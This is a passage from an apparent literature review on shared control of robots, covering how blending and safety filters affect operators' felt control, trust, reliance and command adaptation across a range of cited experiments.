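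Operating part of a robot may influence people's opinions as well. In *Alignment of the attitude of teleoperators with that of a semi-autonomous android*, Kubota, Ogawa and colleagues (2022) had people operate part of an android that held conversations on its own. According to Discover Magazine, 45 participants ranked ten paintings, then watched the android express a preference for the one they had ranked sixth. Some controlled its smile, some its gestures and some nothing.

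*Who's really in control?* (2022), an Osaka University press release, reports that when participants ranked the paintings again, those who had operated the android changed their attitudes significantly more than those who had only watched, whichever part they controlled. This result concerns attitudes and doesn't show that the operators believed they had chosen the android's words.

### Why the results conflict

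In the earlier study by Collier and colleagues, felt control of a robot arm fell as α rose. In the dot task, help raised it. The related experiments fall on both sides:

| Experiment | What the machine did | Felt control as help increased |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, dot | Discarded wrong turns | Higher at 400 and 700 ms, unchanged at 100 ms |
| Ueda and colleagues, cursor | Moved the cursor towards the target | Higher at 33%, similar to manual control up to 90%, then lower |
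| Collier and colleagues, robot arm | Steered towards the object | Lower |
| Takechi and colleagues, robot arm | Moved towards a ball | Similar at a quarter of the weight, lower beyond that |
| Davis and colleagues, artificial hand | Closed the gripper | Lower with help at every delay |

Wen and colleagues favour delay as the explanation. A slow response makes it hard to match a command with its effect, so people give more weight to success. Their results fit this, because help raised felt control only at the two longer delays. But those were also the only delays at which help improved performance. The students may have felt no extra control at 100 milliseconds because the help didn't improve their performance, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of delay from that of performance. Ueda and colleagues found higher felt control at 33% automation without adding any delay, so a long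 delay doesn't seem to be necessary.

Takechi and colleagues found that when the user's weight was 50% or less, people felt more in control if the robot was aiming for their ball. Part of this effect may come from success, because at those weights people whose robot had a different goal always ended up with the robot's ball. A shared goal can't explain why felt control rose in Collier and colleagues' task but fell in Takechi and colleagues' task. Collier and colleagues' robot always had the correct goal, and in Takechi and colleagues' task felt control fell as the robot gained weight even when the goal was shared.

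The evidence on timing is also experimental, since Davis and colleagues varied only the help's start time. Well-timed help reduced the loss of felt control but didn't produce a gain. Timing is a poor explanation for the loss of felt control with Collier and colleagues' robot arm, because the arm never started a movement before the person did.

Disclosure alone can't account for the conflict, though it fits some of the results. The students steering the dot didn't know about the help, while the people using Collier and colleagues' arm and Davis and colleagues' artificial hand did. But Inoue and colleagues announced the help before each trial, and participants' sense of control still rose. Disclosure might still matter more with a robot arm, where a person who expects help can watch for it in the motion. Testing that would require giving informed and uninformed operators the same blend.

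People may also tolerate a machine that removes their errors better than one that adds motion. Every turn the dot made came from a key the student had pressed, and a discarded command left the dot on its existing course. By contrast, a blended arm can move left when the operator has never pushed left, and Davis and colleagues' gripper closed without waiting for its user. This explanation is conjecture, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of help in the same task. Ueda and colleagues' results also count against a strict version of it, because people felt more in control at 33% automation even though the computer added motion to the cursor.

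The amount of visible change to a person's motion may matter more than the kind of change. In the studies by Collier and colleagues and by Fribourg and colleagues, people felt less in control as the motion they saw departed further from their own. These are correlations, though, and people usually also had a smaller share of control when the departure was larger.

The tasks also differed in how much the help could improve success. Collier and colleagues' participants decided when the gripper was in position, so they could usually correct a poor approach before grasping. In the dot task, people raced to the target, and help made them clearly faster at the longer delays. Perhaps people feel more in control only when help visibly improves their performance and they can't easily compare the motion with their own commands. That would fit the artificial hand, where the improvement was large but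 the cable made comparison easy. This is a guess, since no experiment here varied improvement and ease of comparison independently.

On this evidence, operators are most likely to take too much credit for the motion when they keep moving, the machine works toward their goal, the result is good, and small corrections or a delay hide the machine's contribution. Operating a robot over a slow network link could easily meet all these conditions. If delay has the effect Wen and colleagues propose, experiments on responsive laboratory arms may underestimate how much credit remote operators take. Researchers could test this directly by adding half a second of delay to a blended arm and measuring whether operators then feel more in control as α rises.

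## What do studies of blending show about surprise and trust?

An operator who believes they produced the robot's motion has no reason to be surprised by it until it differs from what they wanted or expected. An early user study of policy blending created such differences on purpose.

### Timid and aggressive help

In 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students use a body-tracking system to make a robot arm grasp the farther of two objects on a table.

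For half of the tasks, the experimenters told the robot which object was the target. For the rest, the robot aimed for whichever object was closest to the student's current input, so it had the wrong target until the student's arm made the choice clear. The target was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the body-tracking interface could manage. Every student did all four kinds of task with both timid help, which never took over completely, and aggressive help, which took over completely as soon as the robot was confident enough.

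The average task took about 28 seconds. Tasks with a wrong guess took 30.1 seconds longer than tasks with a right one, and hard targets took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help overall, but only because of the wrong guesses. When the robot guessed right, both kinds were about equally fast on easy targets, and aggressive help was faster for every student on hard ones.

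A working robot should guess wrong less than half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This threshold implies that, compared with the other kind of help, aggressive help loses a little over five times as much time on a wrong guess as it saves on a right one. The estimate is based on only 64 trials, and it would change if wrong guesses were easier to undo.

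The students also rated which kind of help they preferred, and they tended to prefer the faster one (r = 0.66), with some exceptions when the guess was right. On easy targets, opinion was split, and some students chose timid help despite losing a little time because they felt more in control. On hard targets, some strongly preferred aggressive help even though it saved them little time, and said they appreciated its precision.

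While the robot had full control (an arbitration weight of 1), some students followed its motion without realising that they weren't steering. They thought the arm matched their own movement very well, misplacing credit as people did in the dot and cursor experiments. When an aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, students quickly moved against it. This lowered the robot's confidence in its guess, and it went back to following them. Students said they welcomed help as long as they could see that the robot was getting it right.

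The students had practised without help and had to compare two forms of help, so they presumably knew that the robot was helping, if not always when. The experimenters used the unassisted practice as a baseline for times and ratings, but the preference question covered only the two forms of help. The study therefore couldn't show whether anyone would have chosen to work without the robot's help.

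### Faster help that users did not prefer

In 2015, Javdani and colleagues compared their own method, hindsight optimization, with a blend modelled on Dragan and Srinivasa's. Hindsight optimization helps the user towards all the possible goals at once. Ten people who had experience in robotics but had never used the system steered a robot arm with two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup.

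The experimenters called the two systems "method1" and "method2" and explained nothing about either. Participants could still tell them apart as soon as the first trial began, because hindsight optimization moved the arm from its starting position, which showed that it was helping, whereas the blend gave no help until the gripper was near an object.

People finished faster and used less input with hindsight optimization than with the blend, and they agreed more strongly that they could do the tasks quickly. But when asked which system they preferred, on a scale from 1 for the blend to 7 for hindsight optimization, they averaged 2.9. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave the blend 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. A clear gain in speed therefore didn't bring a clear preference for the faster system. The study doesn't show that people preferred the blend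 either, because neither preference result was statistically significant with ten participants.

People felt more in control with the blend than with the newer method, but the two differed less in whether people thought the robot had done what they wanted. Some participants seem to have got the motion they wanted without feeling that they had controlled it. One said that the newer method "did things that I was not expecting". Another got faster with it after some practice but still disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own".

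Javdani and colleagues also plotted the joystick input of two participants who had opposite preferences. The one who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the task and pushed the stick only enough to steer it to the right object. In all three attempts with that method, this person gave no input along one of the three axes of movement, because the assistance was already moving the gripper towards every object along that axis.

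The participant who preferred the blend sometimes pushed against the newer method's help. Javdani and colleagues calculated how the robot would have moved had it known the correct object from the start, and the person sometimes pushed against that motion too. So the robot's guess about the goal can't fully explain the conflict. The robot was probably approaching the object in a way the person didn't want. The participant still finished faster with the newer method than with the blend.

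An arm that moves by itself needs less joystick input from anyone, including someone who distrusts it, so low input alone doesn't show reliance. The first participant's records do look like reliance, but the group averages don't show whether people chose to sit back or simply had less left to do.

### Where the surprises came from

Neither study asked people to report when a movement surprised them, so the evidence about causes comes from comments and from records of people pushing back.

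| Possible cause of surprise | Did the experimenters vary it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot infers the wrong goal | Yes, Dragan and Srinivasa made the guess right or wrong | Tasks took longer, and students moved against the robot |
| Help starts before the operator has committed to a goal | Partly, since one of Javdani and colleagues' two systems helped from the start | Comments about unexpected motion |
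| α jumps | Partly, since aggressive help jumped to full control but also gave the robot more control overall | Slower tasks after wrong guesses, which may have another cause |
| Correct help follows an unexpected path | No | One participant's pushes against help towards the correct object |

The robot's wrong guess about the goal is the best-supported explanation because the experimenters controlled it directly. Its effect also depended on how much control the robot had. When the help was timid, students kept enough control to correct a wrong guess, but aggressive help had already taken over by then.

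A controller may be unable to recognise some wrong guesses. Suppose the operator wants a bowl, but the controller's list contains only cups A and B. The operator's push would be unlikely if they wanted either cup, with a likelihood of, say, 0.02 for A and 0.005 for B. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these likelihoods, so if the cups were equally likely beforehand, cup A gets a probability of 0.8. Cup A had the same probability in the earlier two-cup example, where the operator really might have wanted it, so the same rule would again set α to 0.4 and the operator would feel a pull towards a cup they never considered.

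Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, address this problem by having the robot check whether any goal on its list explains the operator's input. If none does, the robot stops helping and gives the operator full control. The operator can then demonstrate the new task a few times so the robot can add it to the list. In tests that included a user study, this method did better than earlier ones when the goal was missing from the list and still performed well when the goal was there. But returning control changes the operator's share of the motion, which could also surprise an operator who doesn't know why the help has stopped.

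Early help is harder to assess. Hindsight optimization differed from the blend in when it started helping, how it combined the possible goals, and how strongly it acted. The participant who complained of unexpected motion might have been objecting to any of these differences. A fair test would use one controller and change only when it starts to help.

A jump in α could plausibly cause surprise because it abruptly changes the robot's commanded direction. In the two-cup example, the operator's command points straight ahead and the robot's command points 53 degrees to the left. If α jumps from 0 to 1, the commanded direction turns 53 degrees in one control step. If α instead rises over a second in a loop that runs 15 times a second, the direction changes by about 3.5 degrees per step on average. The gradual change should be less startling, but it may also make it harder to notice when the robot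 is wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment can't settle this, because timid help never reached full control, either suddenly or gradually.

An unexpected path is the hardest cause to remove, because better intent inference wouldn't help. Even when the robot identifies the goal correctly, it can take a different path from the one the operator wants. The operator may want to approach a cup from the handle side, for example, or keep the gripper high until the last moment. The evidence for this cause is thin, because Javdani and colleagues plotted only two people's input, and only one of them pushed against the robot's help.

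### Trust ratings when the robot is always right

The clearest link between blending and trust comes from a task in which the robot never made a mistake. In *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) had 24 people use a hand-held controller to steer a robot arm in the next room. They watched a screen and tried, for ten seconds at a time, to keep the gripper on a target moving along a curved path. They also tapped a rhythm on a keyboard so the researchers could see how much attention the steering took.

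Each person did one round with low robot autonomy (α of 0 or 0.2) and one with high autonomy (α of 0.6 or 0.8). They knew the level might change between rounds but not what it was. They had practised at levels the experimenters disclosed, and in the main rounds they correctly rated the robot as more autonomous when its weight was higher. This fits Collier and colleagues' finding that most people could detect a difference of 0.2 in α.

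Participants trusted the robot more in the high-autonomy round, both on a standard questionnaire about its reliability and capability and on the single question "How much do you trust the robot?" They also tracked the target much more accurately in that round, and trusted the robot less when their tracking was poor (r = −0.56).

The experiment made this result likely, because the robot's command was always the exact position on the path. The controller blended positions, so a participant whose hand was 5 cm off the path would have sent the arm a command 5 cm off at α = 0, but only 1 cm off at α = 0.8. More autonomy therefore always meant better tracking. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have been more comfortable with a robot that performed well. They suggest separating the effects of autonomy and performance by giving a high level of autonomy to a less skilled robot.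 If that robot's command were 5 cm off, the blended command at α = 0.8 would be 4 cm off even with a perfect operator, and trust might then fall as α rose.

It's also unclear what people were rating at low autonomy. When α is 0, the robot contributes nothing to the steering, so someone who calls it unreliable may be describing their own tracking or the feel of the controller.

Participants couldn't change the robot's weight in the blend or hand the task over, so the study provides ratings but no evidence of reliance. The workload results are a reason for caution about ratings in general. People reported a lower workload with more autonomy, but their tapping was no more accurate and their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, showed no clear difference. The tapping and pupil measures may have missed a real change, or people may have reported less effort because the task had gone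 better.

Later that year, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, varied the difficulty of the task as well as the robot's share. Another 24 people moved the gripper between nine targets in a ring. The targets varied in size and distance, and the experimenters set α to 0, 0.4 or 0.8 without disclosing it in the recorded trials. Trust ratings depended on both the difficulty of the reach and the robot's autonomy, which suggests that a trust rating is partly a judgement of the task.

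Participants could also have discovered α easily in this system by giving no input. The robot would then have completed a fraction of each reach equal to α and stopped. At α = 0.8, the gripper would have gone four fifths of the way to the next target. But participants were told to finish as quickly as possible, so they had little reason to try this.

### Relying on a robot that makes mistakes

Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, recorded what people chose to do. Their 13 participants sorted coloured objects into boxes using a remote arm that followed a hand-held controller. In shared control, the person moved the arm close to an object and pressed a button to have the robot grasp it. In supervisory control, the robot did the whole task while the person watched, approved its actions and corrected its errors. Both modes are closer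 to traded control than to a blend, because only one party controls the arm at a time.

When the robot made no errors, the task took 116 seconds on average under manual control, 83 seconds under shared control and 44 seconds under supervisory control. Twelve of the 13 participants preferred supervisory control. Under supervisory control, participants looked at the relevant parts of the screen for 48% of the task, compared with 71% under manual control. Watching less is harmless if the robot is reliable, but it could delay the discovery of an error.

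The experimenters then introduced errors into one, two or three of the six actions in each task. The robot either went for the wrong object or box, or chose correctly but missed the grasp or put the object down in slightly the wrong place. Under supervisory control, participants tended to leave five or all six actions to the robot and switch to manual control one to three times, depending on how often it went wrong. When errors were frequent, some participants left only one or two actions to the robot.

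Five participants said afterwards that they would prefer manual control if errors were frequent, and five still chose supervisory control. Twelve of the 13 participants were more willing to use the robot if it missed its grasp than if it picked the wrong object, because a missed grasp took less effort to fix.

Lin and colleagues assumed that fewer interventions meant more trust, but their participants' comments suggest that people may leave a robot alone for other reasons. One person preferred high autonomy because it left them free for other duties "even if the robot is unreliable". That person expected mistakes and relied on the robot without much trust. Corrections are also ambiguous, because someone who fixes a single error and immediately hands back control may trust the robot with everything else.

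The robot always helped openly. In shared control, the participant pressed a button to start each of the robot's grasps, and text on the screen showed whether the person or the robot was in charge. These results are good evidence about a robot that makes mistakes while helping openly. Users might give up sooner on a blend that quietly pulls towards the wrong object, because they would first have to work out that the robot was at fault.

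### A recent comparison with no clear winner

Kalliokoski and colleagues published the most recent of these comparisons in 2025. Their shared method let users shift a telepresence robot's planned path sideways, and the alternative let them switch between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive itself. In both experiments, users steered a simulated robot through a forest with a one-second control delay and tried to avoid pools of toxic waste that the robot couldn't detect. In the second experiment they also had to spot animals, which should have made automatic steering more valuable.

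Eleven of 20 people preferred switching in the first experiment, and ten of 20 did in the second. Ratings of felt control were almost identical for the two methods (5.3 for sharing and 5.1 for switching in the first experiment, 5.45 and 5.65 in the second), and performance was similar too. People who liked switching tended to say it gave them more control and was simpler, while those who liked sharing said it took less effort and handled the delay better.

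A lack of significant differences can mean that a study was too small, so Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". Most were around 0.2, meaning the data are about five times as likely if the two methods are equivalent as if they differ. But the calculation assumed even odds that any real difference would exceed one standard deviation, which is large. The results are therefore good evidence against a large difference but much weaker evidence against a small one. The preference counts are also imprecise, since 21 out of 40 is compatible with anything from just over a third to about two thirds of users preferring to switch.

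People's sense of control is interesting here because users of the earlier version felt they were fighting the robot. The new version kept their changes for longer and showed the planned path in the headset, with the user's adjustment beside it. Either change might have removed the sense of conflict, but comparing two separate studies can't establish which did.

The experimenters explained each control method beforehand, so participants knew that the robot was steering. The published results cover ratings, times and exposure to the pools, but not how often people took over when they had the choice, which would have been a natural measure of reliance.

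### Does better performance bring acceptance?

People do not always accept a loss of control that makes them faster, though engineers often assume they will. Javdani and colleagues expected the same from earlier work, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, and were surprised by their own results. Even in the 2012 data, differences in time accounted for less than half of the variation in preference (a correlation of 0.66).

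The evidence suggests that people readily accept help when it saves them a lot of effort and is either right or easy to correct. Lin and colleagues' supervisory control saved more than a minute per task, and most participants kept using it despite occasional errors. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, some students were enthusiastic about a robot that took over completely on hard targets, where they struggled alone. On easy targets, where help saved almost nothing, the feeling of control decided some students' preferences.

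Javdani and colleagues' result might fit this pattern if their participants, who all had experience in robotics, found the grasping easy enough without early help. That is a guess, since the study didn't vary difficulty. The participants may also have cared less about the time saved than about having to compensate for motion they hadn't asked for, which several of them mentioned.

Newer experiments haven't settled the question. In 2025, Collier and colleagues varied α with a robot that always had the correct goal. In 2026, *SAPS* compared arbitration rules without telling people which one was running. Neither repeated the 2012 comparison of timid and aggressive help after right and wrong guesses. Repeating it would be worthwhile, because controllers now infer goals and plan motions by quite different methods, and the 16% threshold may no longer be close to correct.

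Practice might change people's minds. One of Javdani and colleagues' participants disliked hindsight optimization at first, came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, and thought that more experience might strengthen the preference. But in a three-week study by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot arm were more satisfied with manual control. Javdani and colleagues, who cite the study, note that its participants took about as long to complete tasks with help as without it. The study therefore shows that several weeks of use didn't make participants favour help that saved no time, but not that people will reject help that makes them faster.

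## How do people respond to a safety filter that overrides them?

A blend can change a safe command, whereas a safety filter is meant to change only commands that would lead to danger. People might therefore accept a filter more readily, but they might also resent it more, because every override implies that they were about to make a mistake. A racing simulator is a good place to test this because drivers deliberately stay close to the limit, which gives a filter many commands to correct.

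### Frequent small corrections or rare large ones

*Safety with Agency* compared three groups of drivers over three sessions in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing game. Twenty-nine people drove with the optimizing filter, which makes small changes to the driver's command; 29 drove with the last-resort filter, which replaces the whole command; and 25 drove with no filter.

The optimizing filter acted during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the other filter, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 against 0.305). If both averages cover only the moments when the filter was acting, multiplying each by its share of the time gives 0.056 for the optimizing filter and 0.060 for the other. In that case, the two filters altered the drivers' commands by nearly the same total amount and differed mainly in how they spread the changes over time.

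Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the optimizing filter, which makes small, frequent corrections, than with the last-resort filter. It also protected the car about as reliably. Drivers using the optimizing filter drove more safely and were more satisfied than people who drove unassisted, with no significant loss of felt control or comfort. The study's main claims don't include a gain in trust.

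People felt more in control with the optimizing filter, even though it intervened more often. This makes sense in terms of authority share. The driver's steering has no effect while the last-resort filter is acting, so drivers using that filter had no authority for about a fifth of the time. The optimizing filter reduced drivers' authority for longer, but it usually kept part of what they were doing, so they rarely lost authority completely.

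The comparator model, which holds that people feel in control when a movement matches their prediction, supports the same conclusion. Slightly earlier or firmer braking may match what a driver expects from the car, but abruptly replacing the driver's steering and throttle inputs won't.

But the two filters differed in how often, how early, how suddenly and how strongly they acted, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered to drivers. The developers varied how early the optimizing filter steps in, but only with an automated driver. Repeating that test with people would show whether drivers' sense of control changes steadily with the timing and size of the corrections or drops suddenly at some point.

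### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no loss"

People driving with the optimizing filter did not differ significantly from people driving alone in how much control they felt, even though the filter altered nearly a third of their driving. But the groups were too small to rule out that the filter reduced their sense of control.

Suppose drivers rate their control on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each group. With 29 people in one group and 25 in the other, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.8 points on either side of the measured difference. Even if the two averages were identical, the results would be compatible with a real loss of 0.75 points. A study of this size would detect that loss slightly less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 64 people in each group.

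Researchers who want to show that two conditions are practically the same can run an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If they set that limit at 0.75 points in this example, the two groups would pass only if their averages were within about 0.06 points of each other, which could happen only by luck.

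Even if drivers really didn't feel any less in control, that wouldn't tell us whether they knew how much the filter was doing. They could have known, because arrows on the screen showed each correction as the filter made it. Perhaps the arrows helped drivers feel in control by showing why the car had slowed, or perhaps they made drivers feel less in control by pointing out corrections they would otherwise have missed. The study had no group with the same filter and no arrows, so its results can't show what effect hiding the corrections would have.

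### Ratings of an assistant that wasn't there

The experimenters told the unassisted group that they might receive help, and afterwards asked them to rate the assistant. This group had no assistant, so their ratings must reflect something else, such as how the car handled, how well they had driven, or what they expected from AI help.

This makes the unassisted group a useful comparison. If its members had known they had no help, the assisted drivers might have given higher ratings simply because they had been told about theirs. Giving both groups the same expectation reduces that effect but doesn't eliminate it, because only the drivers with a filter saw arrows showing corrections. Anyone who drove for several minutes without seeing an arrow could reasonably guess that nothing was helping. The assisted drivers' greater satisfaction may have come from the corrections, from seeing an assistant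 at work, or from the better driving that resulted.

The unassisted ratings also provide a baseline for interpreting high scores. If an operator gives a nonexistent assistant four out of seven for "helped me when I needed it", a score of five for a real assistant is only a one-point improvement. Studies that only collect ratings from people with a working filter lack this baseline.

The study's headline results don't show whether drivers came to rely too much on the filter. The third session, which was unassisted, is the right sort of test, because people who depend on a filter should do worse without it. But drivers who lose a filter might fail more often either because they have learned to leave the braking to it or because they have had fewer of the near misses that teach people to recover from a slide. They might also do better than drivers who practised alone, if the filter kept them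 on the track long enough to learn the corners. Finding no difference in a single short session would be weak evidence about an operator who has used a filter every day for a year.

### Fewer collisions, but more getting stuck

An older experiment shows the drawback of a filter that can't find a safe alternative. *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System* (Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues, 2011) tested a filter for an office telepresence robot, a screen and cameras on wheels that a remote worker drives through a web page. The researchers had noticed that remote workers were embarrassed when they hit things in front of colleagues.

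The driver dragged a ball with the mouse in the direction they wanted the robot to go. The software simulated that command a little way ahead and let it through if the path was clear. Otherwise it searched for a similar command that would avoid the obstacle, turning the robot up to 20 degrees away from the driver's chosen direction. If it found none, the robot stayed where it was.

Twenty-four people who had never used the robot drove it from their homes or offices around a course of tables, chairs and whiteboards. Each did one run with the filter and one without, and half used the filter first. They hit 1.08 obstacles on average with the filter and 3.46 without it. They also took longer with the filter, 199 seconds compared with 135.

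Part of that delay came from times when the robot would not move. If a driver made no progress for 30 seconds, an experimenter walked over and moved the robot. When Takayama and colleagues subtracted 30 seconds for each of these stalls, the average delay fell from 64 seconds to 38, which implies 21 stalls among 24 drivers. Someone in the same room could free the robot, but in a sealed or dangerous building the driver would have had to work out which way the software would let it move.

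Although collisions dropped sharply with the filter, people's ratings of the experience did not differ significantly between driving with it and without it on any of 12 adjectives, including "comfortable", "confusing", "frustrating" and "annoying". The researchers used a strict significance threshold because they were testing so many items, so they may have missed moderate differences. Drivers may also have been pleased to hit less but annoyed at getting stuck, with the two effects offsetting each other in the ratings.

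The paper plays down the filter's benefits. When the analysis included drivers' spatial ability, gaming experience and locus of control (how far they believe they control events in their lives), the filter no longer had a significant effect on time or collisions. The simple paired comparison of each driver's runs with and without the filter is more convincing, because differences between drivers can't explain why the same people hit fewer obstacles with the filter. The reported analysis of completion times also has 41 residual degrees of freedom, while a paired comparison of 24 people allows 23, so it may have treated each person's two runs as if they came from separate people.

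Locus of control was associated with speed. People who believed more strongly in their own control took 210 seconds on average, compared with 131 for the others. These averages combine runs with and without the filter, so they don't show whether those people were slower because they resisted it.

The experimenters told drivers in this study that the filter would help with some obstacles, that it might slow or stop the robot, and that its laser could only detect objects at a certain height. The laser scanned a single flat plane and could miss table tops, chairs and people's feet, so a driver who didn't know this might have trusted the filter to stop short of a table it couldn't detect. An arrow on the video also showed which way the robot was driving, so a driver could compare it with the direction of the ball. The paper mentions in passing that operators of other shared control systems are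 sometimes overridden and "might not even be informed about that behavior", but the experimenters didn't test what happens to those operators.

Telepresence has a social side that the racing simulator lacks, because colleagues in the room treat the robot as the person driving it. If the filter makes the robot swerve or freeze during a conversation, they will probably think the driver did it, and the driver may not know why it happened.

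### Two camps among ten people

When the filter acts after a blend, people must judge two sources of interference. Guler and colleagues asked ten people to use a simulated robot arm in virtual reality to pick three coloured cubes out of a cluttered scene and put them in a basket. Each person tried six versions of the system, three with a blend and three without. In each set, one version ignored obstacles, one avoided them through a soft penalty, and one used the BarrierIK safety filter.

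People had three minutes to get used to the system and then made five attempts with each version, in random order. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes, involved more than five collisions, or ended with a cube dropped out of reach. With most versions, about 80% of attempts succeeded.

When participants ranked the six versions, they split between preferring no help at all, with no blend and no obstacle avoidance, and preferring the blend with the BarrierIK filter. Neither group favoured BarrierIK without the blend, although it had the fewest collisions. The blend without the filter caused more collisions than unassisted control and got mixed ratings. People seem to have disliked help that steered the robot into obstacles, and adding the filter fixed much of that.

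The paper's interpretation is that people accept help if it puts safety first and lets them keep control, which fits the second camp. The first camp may have valued an arm that did what they told it to, even if it sometimes hit an obstacle. Hitting an obstacle in a simulation has little consequence, so the same people might choose differently with a real arm next to a glass cabinet.

None of the differences in the combined questionnaire scores was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with only ten participants. For a sample that small and six versions, the test the researchers used counts two versions as different only if their average ranks are at least about 2.4 places apart, out of a possible five. The test can also miss strong preferences when participants disagree. If five people score unassisted control highest and the filtered blend lowest, and the other five do the reverse,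 both versions have an average rank of 3.5 and the test finds no difference between them.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the ratings. Participants tended to rate the version with no help highly for assistance and safety as well as for control. Like the racing drivers who rated an absent assistant, they may have been reporting how well things went. The paper's abstract mentions higher trust, but the questionnaire covered workload, control, assistance and safety, with no separate trust scale.

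### Leaving the driver enough control

Ordinary cars have had a safety filter for decades. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels and cuts engine power when a car starts to spin or slide off the course its driver is steering. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reviewed the evidence when it proposed to make the system compulsory. Stability control is an imperfect comparison for a teleoperated robot because the driver sits in the car and can feel it brake.

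In a study of 120 drivers in a full-size simulator, half had stability control. They faced a car reversing into their lane, a bend that tightened without warning and a sudden gust of wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without the system and in 6 of 179 runs with it. This override helps drivers go where they are steering, which may be one reason people put up with it. A related system, roll stability control, sometimes works against the driver's command by making the car turn less sharply so that it won't tip over.

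NHTSA worried that a filter could keep a car stable by ignoring the driver. For example, a car that locked both front wheels during an emergency swerve wouldn't spin, but it would plough straight into the obstacle. The agency therefore proposed a second requirement alongside the one for stability. In a standard swerve at 50 mph, with the wheel turned far enough, the car must have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering begins. This is close to a legal minimum for the driver's authority share, since it guarantees that a large enough command still produces a large enough movement. None of the robot studies in this section set an equivalent minimum for their operators.

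The agency also described a trade-off in stability systems. Systems that drivers don't notice tend to provide less stability, while the most protective settings need intrusive interventions. If the same holds for robots, designers can't always make a filter both strong and hard to notice. The racing results don't contradict this, because the optimizing filter's corrections were small but visible on the screen.

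Some drivers want to turn the system off, for example to rock a car out of deep snow, where the wheels have to spin. NHTSA proposed to allow off switches, partly because manufacturers feared that drivers would otherwise disconnect sensors and unknowingly disable their antilock brakes. But in some cars the "off" button only weakened the system, so a driver who pressed it could wrongly believe they had full control. This is hidden authority sharing caused by a misleading label. A robot has the same problem if switching off its assistance leaves the collision filter running.

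Another way to protect the operator's control is to let the filter advise without acting. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a system for flying robots in which the filter computes a safe command but the robot carries out the operator's own. The operator feels the difference between the two commands as a force on the hand controller and can give way to it or push through it. The operator keeps all the authority, but the filter can no longer guarantee safety, because a determined or distracted operator can still fly the robot into a wall.

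Zhang and Tron assume that people want different things from such a filter. Someone may want an early, strong push near pedestrians and only a weak one near a wall. Their system lets the operator replay a recorded flight and mark how strong the force should have been at a few moments, then adjusts the filter's settings to match. The split among BarrierIK's users suggests that such adjustment could be useful, although a filter that overrides commands leaves less room for a preference for late warnings.

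### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have given two groups of robot operators the same safety filter and told only one group about it. The racing drivers saw arrows, the telepresence drivers got an explanation beforehand, and the car's manual describes stability control. So the favourable ratings in these studies come mainly from people who knew a filter was there or had reason to expect one.

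The closest evidence comes from simpler tasks. People felt more in control of a dot when they had help steering it, whether the help was unannounced, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, or announced, as in Inoue and colleagues'. In Benda and colleagues' experiment, participants who hadn't been told about a change to their virtual hand were slow to remark on it. One might predict from these results that an unannounced filter would not reduce operators' sense of control as long as its corrections were small. But if the filter stalled the robot, operators would see that it wasn't moving, and those who didn't know about the filter would have to find another explanation.

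The racing study nearly tested this. It included people who expected help and got none, but lacked a group who got help without expecting it. Ideally, half of that group would see arrows. Researchers would have to withhold information from participants and explain it afterwards, as Benda and colleagues did, but they could do so safely in a simulator. They could then ask drivers how much control they had felt and how much of the driving they thought they had done, and compare the second answer with the logs.

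## How do operators change their commands when assistance is present?

Most controllers that infer an operator's goal assume that people use the joystick as they would without help. The controller compares each push with the push an unassisted person would make towards each goal. This stationarity assumption keeps the mathematics manageable because the robot doesn't need a model of how the person adjusts to it. But an operator who sees the arm drifting left will probably push right to correct it, regardless of which object they want to pick up.

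In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested the assumption in two experiments, using an ordinary blend and goal inference adapted from Javdani and colleagues' method.

### Popping bubbles with three levels of help

In the first experiment, 24 people, mostly students, used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting across a screen. Each person played for 60 seconds at each of three arbitration weights (α = 0, 0.5 and 1), in varying order. At α = 1, the controller used the key presses only to infer which bubble the player wanted. The ball crossed the 640-pixel window in well under a second, so it was hard to steer without assistance.

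Players popped more bubbles at each higher level of α. They pressed keys for less of the time at α = 1 than at the other two levels. After each session they described their strategies, and two raters sorted the answers into themes:

| What players described | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific tactic, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
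| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving very little input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

When control was split evenly, many players chose a rough direction and left the fine steering to the controller. One player "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". At α = 1, some players held down a key or pressed keys at random, and one wondered whether the robot was doing everything. Random pressing did no harm because every bubble scored the same, but if a robot had to fetch a particular cup, random input might register as a request for the wrong one.

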